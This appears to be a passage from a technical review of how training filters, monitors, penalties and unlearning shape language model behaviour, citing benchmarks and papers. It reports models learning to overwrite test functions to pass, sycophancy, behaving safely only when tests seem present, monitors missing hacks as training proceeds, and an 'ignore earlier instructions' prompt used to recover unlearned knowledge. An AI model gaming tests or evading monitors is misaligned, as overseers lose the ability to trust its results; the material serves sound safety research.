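The trait falls from 10% of outputs to 2.7% in the first round, which looks like a success. After five rounds the trait is as common as it was at the start, but the monitor flags only a quarter as many outputs. A developer who watched the flag rate would think the filter was still working. Over the ten rounds, the share of outputs with the trait that the monitor catches falls from 87.5% to 20%, although the monitor and the wording of both forms stay the same. With $r = 1$ both forms shrink, and the rare one ends at 0.12%.

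Ordinary selection methods can make $r$ much larger than 2. Suppose a model flatters in 1% of its answers, and a pipeline samples 50 answers per prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating. If flattering answers are always rated above plain ones, 39.5% of the kept answers flatter, so $r$ is about 65. The monitor would then have to catch about 98% of the flattery to keep it from spreading.

False alarms also raise the behaviour's share of the selected data, because they remove clean answers. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of clean answers, the condition becomes $(1-c)r > 1-f$. In the example with $r = 1$, the rare form would start to increase relative to clean answers if the monitor wrongly flagged more than 20% of them.

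In the two-answer example, a round of filtering and copying adds $\ln[(1-c)r]$ to the logit $w$, and a steering vector that is on only during sampling adds its strength $s$. A vector of strength −3 therefore has the same effect as a monitor that catches 95% of the flattery. Using both would keep flattery from increasing even if selection favoured it 400 times as much as plain answers, but only if the monitor still caught 95% of the steered model's flattery. Steering may leave mostly subtle flattery, which a monitor is more likely to miss.

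The formula treats the common and rare forms of a behaviour as separate, but a real model uses the same weights for both. A model that loses the common form could therefore lose the rare one too, as happened in most of the gradient-routing tests, where undetected hacks disappeared along with detected ones. A developer can't count on this without testing for the rare form directly.

### Dropping an answer or penalising it

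Fine-tuning can leave an answer out, but it can't push against it. Reinforcement learning can do either, by screening or by a penalty. Let $p$ be the behaviour's share of sampled answers and $D$ the extra reward it earns. Screening reduces its share of the answers that remain to

$$q = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

and with a mean baseline the average push towards the behaviour is $D\,q(1-q)$. This is the earlier formula for a reward with $q$ in place of $p$, and it is positive for every $c$ below 1. Fine-tuning on screened data can shrink a behaviour, but here the answers that the monitor missed still earn more than clean ones, so screening only slows the behaviour's growth.

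A penalty of $P$ on every flagged answer changes the push to

$$p(1-p)\,(D - cP)$$

which is negative if $P$ is larger than $D/c$. For a behaviour that makes up 10% of answers, the two methods compare as follows:

| Share the monitor catches | Screening | Penalty equal to $D$ | Penalty equal to $2D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $+0.090D$ | $+0.090D$ | $+0.090D$ |
| 50% | $+0.050D$ | $+0.045D$ | 0 |
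| 90% | $+0.011D$ | $+0.009D$ | $-0.072D$ |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | $-0.090D$ |

A penalty that only cancels the behaviour's extra reward does little more than screening. A larger penalty can make training discourage the behaviour, but it also punishes clean answers more when the monitor flags them by mistake.

### A benchmark with a real loophole

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, compares the two methods on a language model that learns to cheat without encouragement. The model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems of medium and high difficulty, and the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. A loophole let the model define that function itself and replace the real tests with ones that always passed. An answer counted as reward hacking if it passed only the model's own version of the tests.

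The researchers trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers per problem and 256 answers per step, and ran each set-up with three random seeds. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, these models hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they gave a correct solution but also overwrote the tests. The function's name varied across the test problems, so the models had not just memorised one name.

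With a perfect monitor, which had access to the real test results, the hacking rate was about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that hacking may be associated with poor reasoning.

The researchers attribute the 0.9% to answers that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests. Those answers earned full reward and passed the monitor, so the model overwrote the tests more often, and some hacking came back with this even though no hacked answer contributed to any update. A penalty could counteract this because it discouraged hacked answers whenever they appeared.

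The other monitors made mistakes. The researchers created two of them by flipping some of the perfect monitor's labels at random, until it was right 90% or 70% of the time. They also trained a probe on the original model's activations, and they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge:

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One of three runs hacked |
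| LLM judge | Protected the model, but it learned less coding | Two of three runs hacked |

With the 90% accurate monitor, the penalty left an average of 15% hacking because one of the three runs learned to hack. The probe did better, though it was only 80% accurate during training. Accuracy counts both missed hacks and false alarms, but missed hacks matter more for keeping a behaviour out. Each run with the probe penalty contained about 51,200 answers, at most three of them hacks, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85–95% of hacks. Random label-flipping, by contrast, guarantees that a fixed share of hacks gets through.

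False alarms mainly reduce useful learning. Monitor accuracy correlated with coding performance, at 0.83 under screening and 0.75 under penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher on coding than models trained with penalties (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). GRPO gives the whole answer one reward, so a mistaken penalty also discourages the good parts of the solution.

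Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%. With five monitors and three seeds, each method had 15 runs, and hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. If the methods were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The formulas above are a better reason to prefer a penalty than this count.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompts, which gave modest and unreliable protection. In some of those runs, the model learned to hack almost completely, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

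### Over-screening and insufficient penalties

Screening can fail by removing too many answers. Suppose a batch of 256 answers includes 10 hacks that the monitor missed. If the monitor drops 26 other answers, the missed hacks make up 4% of the remaining 230. If it drops 206, they make up 20% of the remaining 50, and each counts nearly five times as much in an average over those answers. Correct solutions were rare in the benchmark, so most of the other remaining answers earned little reward and the missed hacks stood out even more. In one run with the probe, the share of answers screened out rose above half. Hacks then dominated the updates, and the breakout took only a few steps.

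Penalties failed when they were too small, as in the run with the 90% accurate monitor. A correct answer earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for using the right format. The penalty was also 3 points, so a hack that the monitor caught kept 0.5 and a hack that it missed earned 3.5. On average a hack earned

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

while an ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5. The model therefore did better by hacking than by trying and failing.

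This doesn't always lead to a breakout, because the advantage of a hack depends on the other answers in its group. If a fifth of the answers in a group are correct and the rest are wrong, the average reward is 1.1, so hacks, which get 0.8, are below average. On a problem that the model never solves, the average is close to 0.5, so hacks are above average. The model initially solved only about 20% of the training problems, so many groups probably had no correct answers. A penalty of this size is weakest on the hardest problems, where an honest attempt is also least likely to succeed.

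Chance also played a part in the failed run. At around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks, which raised the average reward for hacking above the overall average. By step 100, hacks made up about 20% of answers. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1. The condition $P > D/c$ requires a penalty above 3/0.9, or 3.33. If the monitor catches only 70% of hacks, the penalty must be above 4.29. For the rare form in the earlier example, which the monitor catches 20% of the time, it must be above 15.

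A monitor's catch rate measured before training may not hold during training. In the benchmark runs that ended in hacking, the monitors lost accuracy as training went on. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training can stop detecting hacking later, which is one reason they prefer gradient routing. Part of such a decline can happen without any change in how the model writes a given kind of answer, because selection removes the kinds of hacking the monitor catches and leaves the kinds it misses.

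### Training on nothing but clean answers

The 0.9% hacking rate under perfect screening suggests that a habit can survive in parts of an answer that the filter doesn't check. Azarbal and colleagues had shown this more directly in a 2025 experiment, in which training produced a reward hacker even though the labels were perfect.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was incorrect, along with a system prompt that encouraged it to hack by writing a special case to pass the incorrect test. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept one that was not a hack. A language model judged the answers, and they then checked many of them by hand and removed two or three special cases that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest solution. They fine-tuned on these examples without the system prompt.

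After training only on honest solutions, the model hacked more often than before. The increase was nearly as large as from ordinary training on a dataset containing only hacks. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, which could have acted as an inoculation prompt. Comparing training on the filtered data with and without the prompt is more informative, and removing the prompt led to more hacking in every model tested.

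Hacking did not vanish after one round, although the survival condition implies that it should have, because the filter caught all of it. But the filter judged only the final program, and the reasoning before it also became training data. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In a random sample of ten, two looked as suspicious as the worst examples, one was borderline, and seven looked innocent. The model may have learned to think about passing the tests more reliably than it learned to make the honest decision that followed.

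Researchers disagreed about how much of the effect came from this visible reasoning. Subliminal learning from the hack-encouraging prompt could also have caused it. Subliminal learning is usually much weaker when the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, but it still ended higher than after training with the prompt in place. The effect therefore can't be entirely subliminal, although subliminal learning could have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

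A third explanation is the selection of problems. If the filter discarded every problem on which the model usually hacked, the remaining examples would come from problems where hacking was hardly possible. On those problems, talking about tests might be the closest the model could come to hacking, and the data would then indirectly favour hacking. Choosing one honest answer out of ten reduces this bias because it keeps many of the problems on which hacking was common, but problems where all ten answers were hacks still dropped out.

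Fine-tuning on the programs without the reasoning would help separate these explanations. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. Azarbal and colleagues agreed at the time that this test would be valuable, but they had not run it.

The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that honest solutions lower the hack rate, especially if the student hacks often, and that reasoning about tests raises it, especially if the student rarely considers hacking. A clean dataset from a badly prompted model could therefore improve one student and harm another, so the instructions used to sample the data deserve as much attention as the filter's error rate.

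### Why traits spread when nobody rewards them

The surviving habits in both experiments went along with something that the selection favoured. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for such cases. Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an answer, $T$ the model's average level of the trait, and $\omega$ the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

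$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. The covariance is positive if the update tends to raise the probability of answers that have the trait, whether the trait helped earn the reward or only occurred alongside something that did. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads in the second way a hitchhiker.

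The other term measures how much training changes the score of the same answer. It is zero for traits of the text itself, such as flattery, because a sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter when the score comes from a probe or a steering vector, because training may change how the model represents the trait.

The survival condition is a special case of the covariance term. In the first round of the earlier example, the average answer has a weight of 0.925 and the rare form has a weight of 1.6, so $\omega$ for the rare form is 1.73. The covariance is $0.01 \times (1.73 - 1)$, or 0.0073, which raises the rare form from 1% to 1.73%.

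This suggests a quick check that a developer can run before fine-tuning on filtered data. If the model will copy the filtered data, the covariance equals the trait's rate in the kept data minus its rate in all the samples. The developer can score both sets with a test that is independent of the filter, and a positive difference means the filter is selecting for the trait. The check only works for the parts of the text that the test covers. In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, a test of the final programs would have found no hacks, but a test of the reasoning might have given a warning.

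Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a form of sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hint was right and trained three models for each setting, for 100 updates each. To measure sycophancy, they gave the models 512 problems with wrong hints and checked whether the answer changed when the hint did.

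| Training hints that were right | Models that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | None of three in each setting |
| 50% | One of three |
| 75% | Two of three |
| 90% | Two of three |

With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so following the hint beats guessing if hints are right half the time, and working out the answer is better still. The models trained without hints got 99% of problems right when tested without a hint. At the intermediate settings, a model probably acquired whichever habit it began to use successfully first, which would explain why identical settings gave opposite results. The formula's estimate of the total change in sycophancy differed from the direct measurement by less than 0.016 in every setting.

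The formula can only describe changes after they happen, because it needs the updated model's probabilities. In a simulation with a fixed list of possible answers, Soubki and colleagues also confirmed that a trait cannot spread if no answer shows it, however well it would fit the reward. A safety edit that completely suppresses a trait during sampling therefore also stops it from hitchhiking.

Internal features followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems and tracked 15 features of its activations, chosen by how strongly they correlated with correct answers at the start. They froze the layers up to the one where they measured the features, so each text's feature scores stayed the same throughout training. Features associated with correct answers generally became stronger and those associated with wrong answers became weaker, mostly within the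 first three to five updates. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The model kept getting better at maths after the features had levelled off, so a hitchhiking trait can change early in a run, before the task score improves much.

### Loops that select only for the task score

Many automated pipelines have no safety filter and keep whatever solves the task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes one such pipeline in theory. Developers run many copies of a model in a sandbox, an automated scorer checks only whether each copy completed the task, and successful copies go on to the next round. Completing the task then earns a reward even when people would want the model to stop. In terms of the survival condition, declining a task has an $r$ of zero, so no refusal reaches the next round's training data, even if some tasks call for one.

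This effect was measured in the hint experiment, where a reward for correct arithmetic made some models more sycophantic over successive updates, and in the benchmark runs without an intervention, where hacking rose from almost zero to 79%. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four more test environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests, or claiming too confidently that their answers were correct. In some cases the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, which appears to describe the same experiments, reports that the models learned to exploit the weakness in all four environments without being told to cheat.

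In all of these experiments the task score rewarded the bad behaviour or something close to it, so they are weaker evidence about whether safety declines when the score has no such flaw. They also used reinforcement learning, which updates the model after every small batch. A company that collects outputs for months, keeps the successful ones and fine-tunes on them runs the same kind of loop with far fewer and larger steps. The survival condition describes that slower loop more closely than it describes GRPO, but it gives only the direction of change, and a company would have to measure both $r$ and $c$ to use it.

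*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* provides evidence that the damage can stay narrow. Reinforcement learning taught a model a range of hacking strategies and a slight preference for using them. The hacking carried over only to a limited extent to tasks other than coding, and the model showed basically no other misalignment. A loop that selects for task score can therefore make a model cheat without making it dangerous in other ways, so cheating and other dangerous behavior need separate tests.

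### Varied training and general habits

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures so that researchers can test what have mostly been qualitative arguments about them.

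*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, formalizes one such argument, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Reward-seeking means that a model thinks about what its grader wants and acts on that. The toy model sorts answers into those that involve thinking about the reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and the more successful kind becomes more common. In a single environment, thinking about the reward comes to dominate if it starts out more successful or if the model gets better at it faster. Otherwise, a habit specific to the task dominates.

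If practicing reward-seeking in one environment strengthens it in others, adding environments favors it over tricks that work in only one, because training in every environment then reinforces it. In the simplest version of the model, the number of environments required for reward-seeking to win out grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity. The model makes strong assumptions, for example that getting better at a task by ordinary means never helps an answer that considers the reward.

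The same reasoning applies to a trait that a safety edit suppresses. A trait would gain from every kind of conversation in which it raises ratings, so flattery that raises them everywhere would gain more widely than a metaphor that users like only in stories. A monitor tuned on one kind of conversation might catch most flattery there but little elsewhere, so the survival condition would have to hold separately for each kind.

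Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers had found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run sided more with their grader, and less with users or developers, when their preferences conflicted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in size and training, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that reinforcement learning on task scores need not produce a reward seeker.

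## Unlearned models as learners and as teachers

Unlearning aims to remove a capability from the model, whereas filters and monitors only control which outputs reach the update. If unlearning fully succeeded, the capability would stay gone after developers fine-tuned the model on any harmless data or used it to teach another model. In most published tests, the capability at least partly returns after further training of the unlearned model. It returns much more slowly in a student trained from new random weights on the unlearned model's predictions.

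### How a capability survives unlearning

Gradient Difference, the simplest of the three methods that Lee and colleagues use, minimises

$$-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

where both terms are ordinary prediction errors. The losses for Maximizing Entropy and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) also depend only on the model's predictions or activations. None of the three measures whether the weights still hold the capability.

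A made-up example shows how the knowledge can survive unlearning. Let the model's logit for a correct Korean word be $gm$, where $m$ stands for the weights that store Korean and $g$ for the weights that pass this knowledge on to the output. The model starts with $g = 1$ and $m = 5$, and unlearning pushes the logit from 5 to 0. The gradient on $g$ is proportional to $m$ and the gradient on $m$ is proportional to $g$, so $g$ changes much faster. Training ends with $g = 0$ and $m = 4.9$. The logit has reached its target, so no error remains to reduce $m$ further, and the weights still store Korean.

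If someone now trains the model on Korean, the logit rises at a rate proportional to $g^2 + m^2$, which is 24. In a new network with $g = m = 0.1$, the sum is 0.02. Both networks start out about equally bad at Korean, but the unlearned one initially learns it 1,200 times as fast.

A differently worded question can sometimes recover knowledge that a model was trained to unlearn. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. Direct questions recovered 92% of the facts before unlearning and 4% after unlearning with RMU. Adding questions that hinted at the disaster without naming it raised the 4% to 80%, and questions that gave the fact and asked for the event still succeeded every time. More varied training data hardly helped RMU, but it improved most of the methods they tried, and models trained with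 two of those methods then revealed none of the facts under any kind of question.

### Relapse after ordinary fine-tuning

An attacker can restore an unlearned capability by fine-tuning the model on the forgotten material, and a company may restore it by accident when fine-tuning on maths problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in the same models in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*.

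They made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing scores about 25%. One of their methods was RMU. The other was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget examples as answers to avoid. They then fine-tuned each model on six unrelated tasks, including school maths, news classification and recognising paraphrases. In a separate test, they fine-tuned it for one pass on 60 examples from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions:

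| Method | After unlearning (%) | During ordinary fine-tuning (%) | After relearning on 60 forget examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 63 | Not measured |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 63 |
| RMU with invariance | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| NPO with invariance | 44 | 44 | 50 |

The figures for ordinary fine-tuning are averages over the six tasks and three points in each run. RMU had the larger effect at first, but training unrelated to biology removed 81% of it, compared with 31% of NPO's effect. Deliberate relearning removed nearly all of both effects.

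An unlearned model can relapse almost completely even when the fine-tuning data contains none of the forgotten material. On a benchmark of memorised BBC news articles, NPO cut the score for word-for-word recall from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles about what pronouns refer to, brought it back to 57.3.

The invariance method that Wang and colleagues propose adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

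$$\ell_u(\theta) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w\, \ell(w \circ \theta; D)\big\|^2 \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the ordinary unlearning loss, $D$ is a harmless fine-tuning dataset, and $w$ is a single number that scales the model's output. The penalty is small when a slight change in $w$ would barely affect the loss on $D$. It therefore favours unlearned models that fine-tuning on $D$ should change less. Using maths problems as $D$ also protected the model during the other five tasks, and worked better than using the forget set.

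On Llama-3-8B, this raised unlearning time from 15 minutes to about two hours. Average accuracy on the hazardous questions during fine-tuning was 30%, compared with 39% for plain NPO and 71% for the model without unlearning. A method that simulates later fine-tuning during unlearning did equally well but took more than five days.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method, JensUn, whose unlearning survived ordinary fine-tuning without such a penalty. JensUn trains the model to refuse questions about the facts it is meant to forget. After 400 steps of unlearning, accuracy on a set of forgotten facts was 3% following fine-tuning on either unrelated data or the retain set. Relapse is therefore common but not inevitable. However, Peleg and colleagues found that models trained with JensUn sometimes answer with irrelevant text instead of a refusal.

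### Which harmless data bring knowledge back

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, attributes relapse mainly to shared subject matter. Its relearning data range from text close to the forgotten subject to unrelated text, and the closer text brought back more of what the model had forgotten. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute this explanation because the datasets in *BLUR* differ in size, so one pass over each gives the model a different number of updates. When Yoon and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on each dataset and used the best result from any point in training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back answers about Harry Potter nearly as well as text about the books did.

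They argue that similar wording matters more than shared subject matter. In their main experiment, they took a Llama-2-7B model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tried to restore those ten authors' full names with two datasets. One contained other facts about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. The similarly worded questions restored more names for all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of one method, they restored names within a few updates, while the facts about the same authors restored none.

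The reason seems to be that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrases. It raised the model's error more on phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the name that followed. Fine-tuning on the same phrases restored them, and the names came back too. Paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning made the model suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased set, no names returned.

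This is stronger evidence than their reanalysis of *BLUR*, where the three Harry Potter datasets had almost equal wording scores (0.177 to 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1), so their similar effects could have another cause. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a theory in which subject matter could also have an effect. Unlearning may make answers that contain the knowledge rare without changing their probabilities relative to one another, and training on related text may then make them all more likely. The theory covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, such as facts about the invented authors, and not knowledge from pretraining.

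### Relearning the forgotten material

Recent work has slowed deliberate relearning but not stopped it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares unlearning methods from the same starting accuracy, about 40% on WMDP. After short training on the forgotten subject, accuracy recovered under every method, though generally more slowly under the paper's own.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gets closer to lasting unlearning by targeting minor components of the model's activations. Relearning raised accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 25.9% to 31.6%. Targeting random components instead appeared to remove more knowledge at first, but relearning then raised accuracy from 19.9% to 37.6%.

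*RepSelect* (2026) reports reducing the probability of the forgotten answer after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method. These ratios can exaggerate the practical effect. On one test about animal abuse, the reduction was 13% per token, which leaves about 0.1% of the original probability for a 50-token answer but about half for a five-token answer.

Relearning also mixes two effects, because fine-tuning on a forgotten fact can either recover it or teach it anew. One solution is to fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test the others. *Unlearning That Lasts* fine-tunes on two of five forgotten topics, and accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Another solution is to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the capability, as Lee and colleagues do.

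### Training on the unlearned model's own answers

No published study appears to have trained an unlearned model on its own ordinary answers and then checked for relapse. Several studies use a model's own text during unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), a model writes the textbook passages it then unlearns, and Mistral's passages worked at least as well as those from GPT-4o-mini. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses self-generated text as the material to forget, which produced more forgetting than Wikipedia or a general text collection. *CUSE* (2026) is a method for models that handle images and text. It builds on a technique in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model, given extra information, supplies better probabilities for each token.

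The earlier calculations suggest that an unlearned model's own answers are safer to train on than the same amount of human-written text. Training a model on its own unselected answers does not change its weights on average, whereas training on text from another source does. This advantage disappears once the pipeline keeps only the best answers or rewards some of them, as most pipelines do.

A developer also can't rely on the absence of hazardous content in the answers to preserve the edit, since the six datasets that Wang and colleagues used contained no hazardous biology either. If wording matters as much as Yoon and colleagues think, a model's own answers could be a poor choice of training data, because they are likely to share stock phrases with the answers it has unlearned.

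### Matching an ideal teacher

Lee and colleagues asked whether perfectly unlearning the outputs would be enough. They trained small models from scratch to compare an unlearned model with an oracle, a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

In the language experiment, the models had 100 million parameters and the skill to forget was Korean. The reference model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle trained on the English alone. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million parameters and the skill to forget was multiplication and division. Its oracle trained only on addition, subtraction and general English text.

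The researchers then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities. One student began as the reference model, which had both skills, and the other began from random weights. The training text included the unwanted material, so the students also learned how the oracle responded to Korean or multiplication. After training, both students' predictions were almost identical to the oracle's.

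Next, they fine-tuned all three models on the forgotten skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student that began as the reference model relearned quickly. The student with random starting weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle, which had never had the skill. The two networks in the example with $g$ and $m$ differ in the same way. Training a student to match the oracle's outputs doesn't push it to remove whatever the reference model has stored but no longer uses.

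Real developers have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlearned models as teachers. They applied each of the three unlearning methods to the reference model, then trained a randomly initialised student on each resulting model's outputs. With every method, the student resisted relearning much better than its teacher. In some cases, it was nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

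The teacher's quality still affected the student. In arithmetic, the model unlearned with Maximizing Entropy kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and scored 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU model scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned faster than the other teachers' students.

### Unlearn, add noise, distil

Training a new student costs about as much as pretraining, because Lee and colleagues gave it the same number of updates. Their cheaper procedure, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

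1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model. The result is the teacher, with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$.
2. Copy the teacher, then shrink the copy's weights and add noise to make the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skill, or until it has seen the pretraining data once.

The formula for the second step is

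$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the student keeps 40% of each weight and adds noise at 6% of its usual size. With both set to 1, the student is a new network. With $\alpha = 0$, it is identical to the teacher, so the loss is zero from the start and training changes nothing.

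With larger values of $\alpha$, relearning was slower and recovery took more compute. For Korean, robustness increased roughly in line with compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires a decision about every document.

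Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with two other methods meant to resist relearning. One steers training toward weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, and the other adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forgotten material. Both worked well at first but deteriorated under longer attacks, while UNDO remained resistant at every attack strength they tried.

### UNDO on hazardous knowledge

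The results were less impressive on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model they had not pretrained, and attacked it by training it on several mixtures of forgotten and harmless material. UNDO slowed relearning for both biology and cybersecurity, whichever of two unlearning methods they used first. But it also lowered general knowledge scores by about 5 points on average. UNDO was only about as good as the competing methods when they considered both general knowledge and resistance to relearning.

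They used a mild $\alpha$ of 0.25, because the model didn't recover from more damage:

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy on MMLU after distillation (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so the last model was guessing. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of training, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B. In the small experiments, recovering from an $\alpha$ of 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. A company with its own pretraining data and enough compute could train for longer, but no one has shown that UNDO with longer training works as well on a large model as it did on the small ones.

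### DUET: distilling a prompt

An ordinary model can also be the teacher if it is prompted to act like an unlearned one. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses context distillation for unlearning. The teacher is prompted to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter, and the student, which starts from the same weights, learns to behave this way without the prompt.

The method trains the student only on the first token of each answer, to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits for that token. The teacher's likely first words include "Unfortunately" and "None", and a student that starts an answer this way tends to continue with a refusal. For Harry Potter, the training data consisted of 100 questions to refuse and 100 general questions, about 2,200 tokens in total.

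Zhong and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on 500 questions about the books. They scored how closely its answers overlapped with the correct ones, and repeated the test with a prompt telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions:

| Model | Overlap score | Overlap score with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Teacher with the unlearning prompt | 4.5 | 37.6 |
| Student | 6.0 | 7.3 |

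The added prompt cancelled the teacher's instructions but had little effect on the student, whose weights encoded them. The student's MMLU score was unchanged, but its overlap score on general questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3. On hazardous biology questions, the method cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4%.

More elaborate prompts, which presented the questions as research or fan fiction, still got the forgotten information out of the student 36% of the time. These tests all use prompts, so they can't show whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. The student keeps the original weights and learns little more than how to begin a refusal, so the oracle experiment suggests fine-tuning would restore the knowledge quickly. The same concern applies to *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which suppresses knowledge using two auxiliary models and can then distil the combined system into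 the original model.

In an additional experiment, closer to a pipeline in which an unlearned model produces training data, Zhong and colleagues replaced the prompted teacher with one that had unlearned Harry Potter so aggressively that its general abilities collapsed. The same-start student's overlap score fell from 32.1 to 17.4 on the smaller benchmark of 100 questions about the books, and from 84.3 to 42.9 on general questions. The student had learned only part of the forgetting, along with much of the damage. When they took only the answers about Harry Potter from this teacher, the scores were 18.0 and 77.8, so a developer can avoid most of the damage by choosing which of the teacher's predictions to use.

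### Starting weights and hidden traits

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, distillation did not pass on a skill that the teacher still had in its weights. This may seem to contradict subliminal learning, in which students acquired a teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers, even though nobody could see that preference in the data.

Most of the difference comes from the student's starting weights. The students that acquired a preference for owls started from the same weights as their teacher, which makes hidden traits much more likely to transfer. The students that resisted relearning started from random weights, so they had neither the stored skill nor starting weights in common with the teacher. The student that started from the reference model's weights kept the skill, even though its teacher had never had it.

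The two cases also differ in what the teacher's outputs contain. The owl-loving teacher's numbers contained traces of its preference, whereas good unlearning makes a model behave as if it lacked the skill, so its outputs contain little information that a student could use to learn it. If unlearning is incomplete, a new student can learn whatever parts of the skill still appear in the outputs.

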